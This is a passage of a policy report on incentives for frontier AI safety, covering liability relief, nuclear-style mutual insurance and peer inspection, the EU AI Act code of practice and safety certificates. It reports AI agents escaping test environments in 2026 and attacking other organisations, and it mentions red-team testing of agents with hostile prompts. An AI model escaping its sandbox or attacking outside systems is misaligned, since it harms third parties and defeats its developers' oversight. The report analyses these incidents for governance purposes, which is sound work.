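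The developer reports under both of the last two rules in the table, but the rules have opposite effects on its incentive to prevent incidents. With the concealment penalty, each incident costs it $30m, nearly twice the $16m it expects to pay without any relief. With confidential reports, the expected cost falls by a quarter to $12m, so it has less reason to prevent an incident. The company whose computers the agent broke into may also never learn whom to sue. A government could limit these problems by telling the victims and by granting relief only to developers that report promptly, fix the fault and pay for the harm.

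## Nuclear power: capped liability, shared insurance and peer inspection

SB 813's original shield and the RISE Act would spare developers some lawsuits, but neither provides money for the people their models harm. American nuclear law has also limited liability since 1957, by capping what the industry can owe the public after an accident, but it requires plant owners to insure themselves up to the cap. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the owners created a body that inspects their plants, and its grades affect what they pay for insurance. Several writers on AI want to copy parts of this system, and in September 2026 three of them proposed that frontier developers jointly set up an insurance company.

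### Why Congress capped liability

In the mid-1950s the federal government wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants. Manufacturers feared that a single accident could bankrupt them, and insurers had no accident record to base their prices on. The insurers eventually formed pools that would cover $60m per plant, but a 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident could cause $7bn of property damage.

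The Price-Anderson Act became law on 2 September 1957. It added $500m of public money to the private insurance and capped liability at the total. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, this helped to encourage private investment. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors.) Congress later replaced the public money with contributions from the industry, so plant owners now pay for two layers of cover:

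- Each site must carry $500m of private liability insurance, the most that insurers sell.
- If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158m per reactor. They owe nothing until an accident happens. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives a yearly limit of $24.7m per reactor, so paying in full would take more than six years.

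Together the two layers come to about $16.1bn per accident, according to the American Nuclear Society. Congress would have to approve any payment above that, and the act does not specify where the money would come from.

If an accident did $50bn of damage to the public, the site's insurer would pay $500m and the reactor owners together would pay about $15.6bn. Payment of the remaining $34bn or so would depend on Congress. A company with two reactors, including the one that failed, would pay about $316m in shared charges, while a company with 20 well-run reactors would pay about $3.2bn.

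Besides agreeing to pay for one another's accidents, owners give up legal defences. If the NRC declares an accident "extraordinary", victims need only prove that it harmed them, not that anyone was careless. The NRC decided that Three Mile Island did not qualify. The insurance also covers manufacturers and contractors, so the companies that build reactors no longer face ruinous lawsuits.

### Whether the cap makes owners careless

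Critics call the cap a subsidy. They argue, in the reference publisher EBSCO's summary, that nuclear power could not exist without the cap, that it protects even negligent owners, and that the fund would not cover a large accident. The fund does look too small, given that Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost about $190bn, including the work at the plant.

The value of the subsidy is less clear, because a cap on liability for very rare accidents saves little in an average year. The Congressional Budget Office (2008), in *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity*, estimated it at about $600,000 a year per reactor. That would not sustain an industry by itself, although an average understates what the cap was worth in 1957 to companies that feared ruin.

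A liability cap weakens an owner's incentive to take care only if it lowers what the owner would otherwise pay. Most plant owners could not pay $50bn in damages anyway, and the shared fund gives victims money that a bankrupt owner could not. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that a high enough cap should do little harm, because beyond a certain level of damage, further liability probably does not make owners more careful.

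Sharing the cost of an accident among reactor owners may weaken their incentive to be careful more than the cap does. In the example, the owner at fault pays the same charge per reactor as every other owner, and the $316m it pays is about 0.6 per cent of the damage. It still has a strong reason to be careful, because an accident would probably destroy its own plant. An AI developer has less of this incentive, because an agent that damages somebody else's computers leaves the developer's model and data centres intact.

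Kierans and colleagues suggest that liability caps could persuade frontier AI labs to adopt rigorous safety standards voluntarily, with a federal body to certify them. Price-Anderson is a weak precedent for this. Its cap led companies to build reactors, but it did not lead them to join a voluntary standard, because reactor owners must buy the insurance.

### How nuclear companies inspect one another

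At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a fairly minor cooling fault led to a partial meltdown. Investigators blamed poor emergency training and badly designed instruments and alarms. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. One company's failure had hurt the whole industry, which founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979.

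INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team, which includes experienced staff from other companies, watches the plant's operators at work, and INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO does not publish the grades, but Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of its early years, describes a yearly meeting where it shows the companies' chief executives how every plant did. An executive whose plant did badly therefore has to face the people whose businesses it endangers.

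Secrecy encourages plant staff to admit mistakes, since they are not handing evidence to reporters or lawyers. But it also keeps people who live near a plant from learning that it received a poor grade.

Embarrassment was not always enough to make a plant's owner act. Rees recounts how the owner of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, failed for years to act on INPO's criticism. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the company's board that senior managers were to blame, and the top executives soon left. The board listened to INPO once it knew the NRC might keep the plant closed.

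In its first 15 years, INPO went beyond criticism and persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed particular safety problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. INPO's board consists entirely of executives from the companies it inspects.

Insurance discourages owners from leaving INPO or ignoring it. The NRC requires owners to carry at least $1.06bn of insurance at each site, separate from the liability cover, to pay for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by its policyholders, provides this insurance for every licensed site. NEIL considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums, and it has required policyholders to belong to INPO. Membership is voluntary in law, but an owner that left would risk losing its insurance, and with it its licence, so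 the benefit of membership is highly excludable.

American Nuclear Insurers, which sells the $500m of liability cover, does its own checks. Trout reports that it employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and bases each premium partly on an engineering score from the inspections.

Devanney, a critic of INPO, writes that a plant's dues are about as large as its liability premium. He calls INPO a monopoly obsessed with paperwork and argues that the big utilities control it and do not welcome new competitors.

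### How much INPO improved safety

American plants perform far better than they did when INPO began. James Ellis, then its chief executive, told the commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical plant had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and none by 2010. Over the same period, a typical plant's output rose from 63 per cent to more than 91 per cent of its capacity.

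It is hard to tell how much of this is due to INPO. Every nuclear utility joined, so there are no outsiders to compare with the members. Over the same years, the NRC tightened its rules on training and equipment in response to Three Mile Island. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and larger companies bought plants and had good reason to keep them running. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), even INPO's Jeff Place gives the utilities' own teams most of the credit and describes INPO as one of several organisations that helped.

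Emergency shutdowns are also only an indirect measure of the risk of a meltdown. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio found a large cavity that acid had eaten into the lid of the reactor vessel. Both INPO and the NRC had missed it. INPO probably helped make plants safer, given its record of getting them to fix problems, but no figure isolates its effect.

### A mutual insurer for frontier AI

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Cristian Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani propose a mutual insurer that would do for AI much of what NEIL and INPO do for nuclear power. Frontier AI companies would put their own money at risk, and the mutual would enforce safety standards, organise peer reviews of incidents and pool safety research. Like Ball, they doubt that lawsuits can manage frontier risks, partly because lawyers usually settle a case instead of experts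 investigating it.

Trout's 2025 paper sets out a fuller design. The law would require only the few frontier developers to buy insurance, and only against named catastrophes, such as a failure of critical infrastructure or an attack with biological weapons. Each would need cover of about $2bn or more. Developers could not use a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would do little to correct the parent's overconfidence or its urge to race. They would instead pay premiums to the mutual, which would return any surplus to them.

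An insurer can enforce a standard by raising a careless member's premium, refusing to renew its policy, or rejecting a claim if the member broke the policy's terms. Trout suggests developers could lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear companies do. He expects the mutual to be the only insurer in its market, so a developer it rejected could not buy insurance elsewhere. If developers failed to set up a mutual, he would have the government force ordinary insurers to cover them jointly, at much higher premiums.

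The mutual would also have a better reason to investigate incidents than a defendant's lawyers do. Suppose a member's agent breaks out of a test environment and damages a hospital's computers. The developer's lawyers would want to limit what the hospital can prove, but the mutual would need to know the cause, because the same fault at another member could lead to the next claim. Under peer review, though, experts from rival developers would inspect a member's systems, and that member might reasonably object.

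All three authors have a business interest in AI insurance. Kvist and Dattani founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI agents and promotes its own safety standard, AIUC-1. Trout is a research fellow there. The company launched in July 2025 with $15m in funding (Fortune, 2025) and has backing from the Lloyd's of London insurance market. A mutual would need standards, audits and underwriters, which AIUC could supply. Kvist also used to work for Anthropic, a likely member of the mutual. Trout states in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that he finished the underlying research before joining AIUC and that the company did not fund it.

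### Whether developers would join without a legal duty

Insurers told Trout that a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover might cost 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit each year. At that rate, $1bn of cover would cost $60m to $100m a year. The developer in the earlier example had an expected liability of $8m a year for a $1bn harm, so it would go without the insurance if it had plenty of cash. A mutual would charge less than an ordinary insurer, but to match the expected loss it would have to charge only about an eighth of the $60m.

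A voluntary mutual could also lose its safest members. If everyone pays towards one member's disaster, the safest developer subsidises the most reckless one unless premiums accurately reflect each developer's risk, and nobody has the data to set them that way yet. The mutual could expel a reckless developer, but without an insurance requirement that developer could carry on uninsured, whereas a reactor owner without insurance would lose its licence.

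Public share sales or new laws could also push developers to insure. Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to sell shares to the public, which is drawing attention to gaps in their insurance cover, according to Kvist, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Legislators could make developers liable for one another. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a scheme of shared residual liability, which would increase the money available to victims and tie each developer's finances to its rivals' conduct. Developers might then monitor one another and set up a mutual insurer to share the cost, as many of the largest American law firms have done.

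### Which conditions hold for AI

Nuclear power has few operators. When the Deepwater Horizon commission studied INPO, only 26 companies owned American power reactors, at 66 sites. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* lists this among the differences that would make INPO hard to copy in the oil industry. Frontier AI is even more concentrated than nuclear power, so this obstacle does not apply to it, at least within the United States. David Victor, a policy professor who sits on INPO's advisory board, argues in the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) that a few companies could cover most of the frontier market and should start in the United States before expanding abroad.

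Having few members makes inspection easier but insurance harder. If five developers shared a fund the size of the nuclear one, each would owe about $3.2bn for a rival's disaster. AI developers also compete with one another, whereas most nuclear utilities in 1979 had a regional monopoly and so lost little by teaching one another. Victor expects few AI companies to lend out key employees or risk their trade secrets, and suggests that the inspecting body hire its own engineers on good salaries.

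Nuclear companies share a reputation, but AI developers do so only partly. A serious AI disaster would probably bring public anger and new laws for every developer. After a smaller failure, though, customers can switch to a rival, which then gains from the accident. Victor doubts that any incident so far has been serious enough to produce a real system of self-regulation.

The condition that AI most clearly fails to meet is a strong regulator behind the club. INPO could rely on the NRC's power to close a plant. William Reilly, who co-chaired the oil spill commission, called INPO a complement to government regulation, not a substitute. No American agency can withdraw a frontier developer's licence, because developers do not need one. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the White House accord names no agency to supervise it. California's law on frontier developers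 limits fines to $1m even for an incident that kills more than 50 people, according to Schwarcz and Wolff. Victor thinks the American government can no longer make a credible threat, whoever is president.

Nuclear accidents and near misses are easy to count because reactors have standard instruments. A reactor design also runs for decades, so last year's record helps predict next year's. AI only partly meets these conditions. Developers can count break-outs and other failures, but without a settled definition of an incident, different developers' counts are hard to compare. Developers also replace their models so often that a good record with one model is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

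Insurers can cover ordinary AI failures but not catastrophic ones. *The coverage gap*, from aicentral, reports an executive at the insurance broker Aon as saying that insurers could absorb a loss of $400m or $500m from a single company. Insurers cannot price a fault in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once. Munich Re's largest limit for errors by AI models is $50m, and the head of one AI insurer told Hindustan Times that the billions in cover the biggest developers want do not exist.

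Catastrophic nuclear accidents were not insurable in 1957 either. Congress made them insurable by capping liability and adding public money, and it later required every reactor owner to contribute. It could do the same for AI and create a regulator, but Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports that the competing bills are unlikely to advance soon. Until a law passes, a mutual insurer would depend on developers that can afford to insure themselves and can leave whenever its demands become expensive.

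## The EU code of practice: less regulatory burden for signatories

The AI Act, a law passed in 2024, imposes safety duties on AI developers that sell in the European Union (EU). Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice, which offers a recognised way to show that they have met those duties. Signing reduces their regulatory burden.

### Duties that apply with or without a signature

The Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the Act's current wording, lists four duties for any company that provides such a model:

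- Keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request.
- Give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do.
- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

Developers that release a model and its weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties. This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

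Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk. According to a summary by Nemko Digital, a compliance firm, these developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, could not enforce the duties until a year later. It can now demand documents, test models itself and order corrections. In serious cases it can restrict a model's availability in the EU.

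The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)* reproduces the grounds for a fine, which include ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer. A developer can therefore be fined for not cooperating with the AI Office even if its model is safe.

Independent experts drafted the code of practice, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is meant only for developers of models with systemic risk. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the code is not legally binding and is not meant to add to the obligations in the Act. A developer that never signs, or that signs and later withdraws, has the same legal duties as a signatory.

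### What a signatory gains

Article 53 lets developers rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance. A developer that does not rely on one must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate. A signatory therefore has to show that it follows the code, while a non-signatory has to show both that its own method is adequate and that it follows it. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, promises signatories less administrative work, more legal certainty and more trust.

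Signatories can also expect fewer requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 warn that developers outside the code may receive more of these requests, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. This is a forecast of how officials will behave, and signing the code does not give a developer a right to fewer requests.

Signing may also reduce a fine. Article 101, quoted in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, requires the Commission to take commitments made in codes of practice into account when it sets the amount. The article does not require a lower fine or specify a percentage. A signatory that broke a rule despite honest efforts to follow the code could hope for leniency, but one that ignored its commitments would have a poor case for it.

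Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code consistently. This gives them early notice of how officials read the text and some influence over it.

Signing the code does not prevent an investigation, cap a fine or stop anyone from suing. Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* notes that following the code does not guarantee compliance with the Act. A developer can also get part of the benefit without signing, by adopting the code's measures, telling the AI Office that these are its alternative means of compliance, and arguing that the Commission has already judged them adequate. Only signatories receive lighter supervision, a place on the taskforce and consideration of their commitments when fines are set, and the last two benefits are hard to value.

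### The stronger protection of a harmonised standard

Under Article 53, only companies that comply with a European harmonised standard get a firmer legal benefit, the presumption of conformity. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. If a company meets one, the regulator must assume that the company has met the legal duties the standard covers, unless the regulator can show otherwise.

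Suppose the AI Office doubts that a developer's technical documentation is detailed enough. If the developer had followed a harmonised standard on documentation, the AI Office would have to show why the documents still fell short of the Act. A developer that had followed the code instead could cite this as evidence, but the AI Office would not have to presume that the documents were adequate.

The presumption works much like the rebuttable presumption of reasonable care in the 2025 version of California's SB 813, except that it binds a regulator and does not affect injured people's claims. It covers only what the standard covers, so a standard on documentation would not help a developer with copyright. Under Article 53, developers may rely on the code "until a harmonised standard is published", so they may be using a different route to compliance in five years.

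### What the safety and security chapter requires

The safety chapter turns the brief duties in Article 55 into a procedure that covers a model's whole life:

1. The developer writes a safety and security framework. It explains how the company will assess risk, which levels of risk it will accept and who inside the company is responsible.
2. It examines every model for four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. It also has to consider whether the model creates other systemic risks, such as risks to fundamental rights.
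3. It tests the model, usually with independent outside evaluators, and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be.
4. It compares the results with its own limits. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards, restricts the model or does not release it.
5. It protects the weights against thieves, including its own staff.
6. It sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of release, which explains why the company considers the risk acceptable.
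7. It monitors the model after release and reports serious incidents. The deadlines run from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days for some other harms. A serious cybersecurity breach must reach the AI Office within five.

The reporting rules are more specific than anything the White House task force has offered. The chapter is also broader than the security conditions attached to Biden's land leases and chip exports, because it covers what a model might do as well as the risk of theft.

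The code's main weakness is step 4, which requires developers to set and defend their own limits but sets no common limit. Two developers could therefore reach different decisions about equally dangerous models and both follow the code. The code falls between a condition on spending and the fixed safety level in the compute-discount example, because the AI Office can question a lax limit but has no agreed number to compare it with.

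Following the chapter takes a lot of work. In *EU AI Act*, the law firm Latham & Watkins calls the code's obligations extensive and warns that its guidelines on compliance and audit structures may clash with how companies already divide responsibility.

### Who signed and who refused

The first list of signatories, published on 1 August 2025, had 26 names, according to Kroet (2025). By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with smaller developers such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Cohere. The list has shrunk, but the large American companies on it have stayed.

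Some signatories had complaints. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, announced in July 2025 that the company would sign, but said it was still concerned that the Act and the code could slow Europe's development and use of AI.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. In July 2025 the company said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. The Commission replied that xAI would have to demonstrate compliance with the transparency and copyright duties by other means. Because the code lets developers sign chapters separately, xAI could use the code as an easier way to show compliance only where the terms suited it.

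Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in July 2025 that the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and went far beyond the scope of the Act. If he was right about the scope, a company could meet its legal duties more cheaply by not signing. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta had still not signed at the end of July 2026. Meta was not on the September list either.

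In July 2026 Meta joined a separate code under the Act, on labelling AI-generated content, according to Bug.hr's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika*. As with the general-purpose code, companies can sign it or show compliance in some other way, and those that do not sign may face greater scrutiny, according to Garina (2026) in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*. More than 180 organisations are on the labelling code's first list of signatories, but the two codes' totals are not comparable because this one covers a much wider range of companies. Meta's decision to sign only the labelling code suggests that it rejected the general-purpose code because of its content.

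DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other leading Chinese developers do not appear on the September list either. They may have refused to sign, or they may never have replied to the invitation. The duties still apply to them if they put models on the European market.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, as Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

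Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two kinds of request. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other covered copyright and training data, and went to companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

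The Commission did not publish the recipients' names, but in October its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received binding requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). AI agents from both American companies had broken out of tests that summer and attacked other organisations. The AI Office wrote to the two companies after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

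ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission questioned the two companies again on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen confirmed that the companies had been reporting incidents, but the reports did not give her officials an overall picture, and the officials had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers do not always know what their agents are doing. A duty to report is of limited use when the developer is unaware of an incident, however well the code defines one.

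In December, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month or in January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The legal basis for a case is uncertain because the Act exempts research activities, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers an agent that escapes during a test. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Signing the code may even have weakened the two companies' position, because they promised to manage risk throughout a model's life, including before release, and officials can compare what happened with that specific text. A developer that hadn't signed could argue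 more freely about how far the Act applies to its internal research.

### Whether signatories get easier treatment

There is little public evidence so far that signing protects anyone from the AI Office. The first two companies that Virkkunen named, which are also the first two that may face formal proceedings, had both signed the whole code. But they had also caused the most serious known incidents, which no regulator would overlook because of a signature. A fair comparison would be with a non-signatory that had caused similar incidents. Borak mentions a hacking incident involving a Meta model among the events that preceded the requests, but the Commission has not disclosed whether it questioned Meta.

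The AI Office did treat companies differently when it sent its copyright requests, leaving out those that had published a summary or had been talking to it informally. Signatories probably had an advantage because they meet officials regularly through the taskforce, but an outsider that published its summary on time would also have avoided a request. The office seems to have decided based on whether a company had engaged with it.

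In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler concludes from the requests that the office expects developers to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in some other way. Mätzler is a partner in a firm that represents AI developers before European regulators, and he describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. If he is right about what the office expects, the code is becoming the benchmark even for companies that rejected it, which increases the code's influence and reduces the advantage of signing.

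The AI Office has its own reason to favour signatories, because it has only 140 staff, of whom 40 work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. Reading reports in a common format takes less time than working out how each company has designed its own system, so lighter supervision of signatories would save effort for the office as well as the companies. But after a serious incident the office has to send detailed questions anyway, and both sides lose most of that saving.

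### What signing is worth to one developer

An invented developer with a worldwide turnover of €20bn a year shows how small the reward can be and still work. Its maximum fine is 3 per cent of €20bn, or €600m. (The €15m figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500m.) Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that the Commission fines it, and that the fine would be a third of the maximum. The expected cost is then

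0.02 × €200m = €4m a year.

Suppose also that signing would reduce any fine by a tenth and save €1.5m a year in lawyers' and engineers' time, but that the code requires measures costing €1m that the company could otherwise avoid.

| Yearly cost | Stay out | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work that the Act requires | €20m | €20m |
| Extra measures in the code | €0 | €1m |
| Proving compliance and answering requests | €2.5m | €1m |
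| Expected fines | €4m | €3.6m |
| Total | €26.5m | €25.6m |

Signing saves the company €0.9m a year, so it signs. The €20m of safety work doesn't affect the decision because the company has to pay for it either way. The reward for signing has to cover only the cost of the extra measures. If the code required no extra measures and signing cost €100,000 a year in legal advice, a 2.5 per cent reduction in expected fines would cover that cost without any saving in paperwork.

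The same arithmetic can explain why a company might refuse to sign. If the company thought the copyright chapter would cost it an extra €5m a year in lost training data, signing the whole code would leave it €4.1m worse off. Signing only the safety chapter, as xAI did, might still save it money.

The threat to the developer is probably larger than the fines alone. If it earns a quarter of its turnover in the EU and the Commission takes its model off the market for a month, the developer would lose more than €400m in sales. A reputation for cooperation could be worth more in such a dispute than a 10% reduction in a fine, though the Act does not promise signatories any advantage in such disputes.

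### Whether the reward or the duty does the work

The code has done better on participation than any other friction-reducing offer in AI. Most leading Western developers have signed it, and it covers their most dangerous models. The Commission did not have to supply electricity or limit victims' right to sue in return. Because the code is a single text, its signatories also share something close to a common safety standard, which the other offers lack.

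But the code can offer this reward only because the AI Act imposes binding duties. Without the Act, the developer in the example would face no fine that a signature could reduce and no regulator whose questions it could avoid. Signing would cost it €21m a year in safety work and bring it nothing. A government with no binding rules therefore cannot copy the code and expect the same response. The reward influenced how developers chose to comply, but there is much less reason to think it caused the safety work itself, which the law also required of Meta, which did not sign.

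The reward is also worth less when the threat of enforcement is weaker. If the developer in the example believed the Commission would never fine anyone, the €0.4m saving on fines would disappear, and the developer would probably not spend €2.5m on answering questions either. That belief is plausible. When the Commission announced an €890m fine on Google under a different law, President Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price", as Soares recounts. In July, researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its new powers anyway. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind that appeal, expects the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

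Critics also argue that companies signed partly because they had helped to soften the text. The AI Office invited model developers to separate workshops with the experts who wrote the drafts. After the third draft, seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final version again required signatories to consider such risks, but they must assess only the four named dangers for every model.

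This timing fits the critics' account but does not prove that lobbying caused the change, since the drafters also needed a code that engineers could carry out. Meta's complaint that the code went too far shows that companies did not get everything they wanted. Whatever caused the change, drafters face a trade-off between stricter measures and more signatures. The developer in the example, who gains €1.9m a year from signing, would accept a code whose extra measures cost €1m but reject one whose extra measures cost €3m. Drafters who want signatures therefore have to stay close to what the law already requires.

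Weakening this code matters more than weakening an ordinary voluntary standard, because companies that did not sign can defend their own methods by comparing them with the code. A weak passage therefore lowers the standard for Meta and DeepSeek as well as for the signatories. The Commission can correct this by asking for a revision, or by judging that a company followed the code and still broke the Act. Formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic would test whether the Commission is willing to reach such a judgment, and a fine on either would give the first indication of how much signing reduces a fine.

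## Certificates and trust labels

Developers benefit from signing the EU code because a regulator enforces the law behind it. A certificate can benefit them without a regulator if customers care about safety but cannot judge it for themselves. A bank choosing an AI agent for its call centre can compare prices and try each product for a week, but it cannot see how an agent would cope with a determined fraudster. The vendors know more, and all of them will claim their products are safe. If the bank trusts an outside body's certificate, a vendor that holds one can win the contract, charge more or buy insurance more cheaply.

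### When a label separates safe firms from unsafe ones

A label helps buyers most when safe firms get it and unsafe firms do not. If any firm can apply, this happens when

cost of passing for a safe firm < gain from the label < cost of passing for an unsafe firm.

Suppose 100 vendors each sell a customer-service agent, and 60 of the agents are safe. Each vendor's customers would pay $5m a year more for an agent they knew was safe than for one they knew was unsafe. Without a label, they cannot tell which agents are safe, so they pay every vendor 60 per cent of that premium, or $3m.

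A certifier offers a label to vendors whose agents survive a series of attacks. A safe vendor can pass for $1m a year, but an unsafe one would have to spend $8m rebuilding its product. Only safe vendors apply, and buyers assume that a vendor without the label is unsafe and pay it no premium. Later, to attract more clients, the certifier replaces the attacks with a review of written policies. An unsafe vendor can now pass for $2m, because it only has to hire somebody to write the policies.

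| | Demanding test | Easy test, buyers still trust it | Easy test, buyers know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors with the label | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that a labelled vendor is safe | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Premium for a labelled vendor | $5m | $5m | $3m |
| Safe vendor's gain, after costs | $4m | $4m | $2m |
| Unsafe vendor's gain, after costs | −$3m, so it stays out | $3m | $1m |

In the last column, buyers would do as well by picking a vendor at random as by relying on the label. Safe vendors are $1m worse off than if the label had never existed, but no vendor drops it because buyers would take a missing label as a sign of failure. A label can therefore stay in wide use long after it has stopped distinguishing safe vendors from unsafe ones.

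Raising the fee would be a poor fix. Both kinds of vendor pay it, so a higher fee would not widen the $1m gap between their costs, and a fee high enough to deter the unsafe vendors would leave the safe ones with less than $1m of the $5m premium. The certifier instead has to restore a test that is hard for an unsafe product to pass.

A bigger premium also gives unsafe vendors more reason to pass the test. If it rose above $8m, they would pay to pass even the demanding test. That would be good if they spent the $8m making the product safer, but bad if they spent it training the agent for that particular test.

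### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies management, not models

Several of the largest developers already hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. To qualify, a company must assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. Private certification bodies carry out the audits, and a companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for those bodies.

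The think tank CEPA names Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders. Meta and xAI are not on its list. The certificates cover different things:

- Google Cloud announced its certificate in December 2024, as Manfra (2024) reports. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* gives the scope as Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app.
- Anthropic (2025) obtained a certificate for its AI management system in January 2025.
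- Microsoft holds one for the models it offers through Azure AI Foundry, including OpenAI's, and for Security Copilot.
- OpenAI claims coverage for its consumer and business products and models, according to Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement*.

A management system is a company's set of procedures for finding and handling risks. An auditor can confirm that a developer has a procedure for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, without judging whether the developer decided correctly. Google Cloud acknowledges that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Anthropic had held its certificate for more than a year when its agents broke out of their tests in the summer of 2026. The auditors had not certified the agents, so the incident does not show that the auditors made a mistake.

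A developer with dangerous models could therefore pass if its paperwork were excellent. Because both OpenAI and Anthropic hold the certificate, it doesn't help a customer choose between them. It does distinguish them from small vendors, which CEPA expects to struggle with the cost of consultants and auditors, but a small vendor isn't necessarily less safe.

The certificate has no special standing under the EU's AI Act either. In July 2026, European standards bodies published a separate standard on how providers of high-risk AI systems should organise their quality controls. Once the Commission recognises it, companies that follow it will gain the presumption of conformity. CEPA expects companies to adopt the certificate's standard for their customers and the European one for regulators.

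### AIUC-1 tests the product and leads to insurance

AIUC, whose founders helped propose the mutual insurer, certifies AI agents against its own standard, AIUC-1. Such an agent might issue refunds or change a customer's booking. According to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for compliance services, the standard has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory controls and 65 optional ones.

According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC helps the applicant fix gaps in its policies and software, then attacks the applicant's AI agent to see whether it leaks data, invents facts or misuses its tools. An outside auditor judges the evidence. Sensiba, one of the audit firms, says that auditors must examine the production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent is tested with thousands of hostile prompts. The audit happens once a year and the technical tests at least once a quarter.

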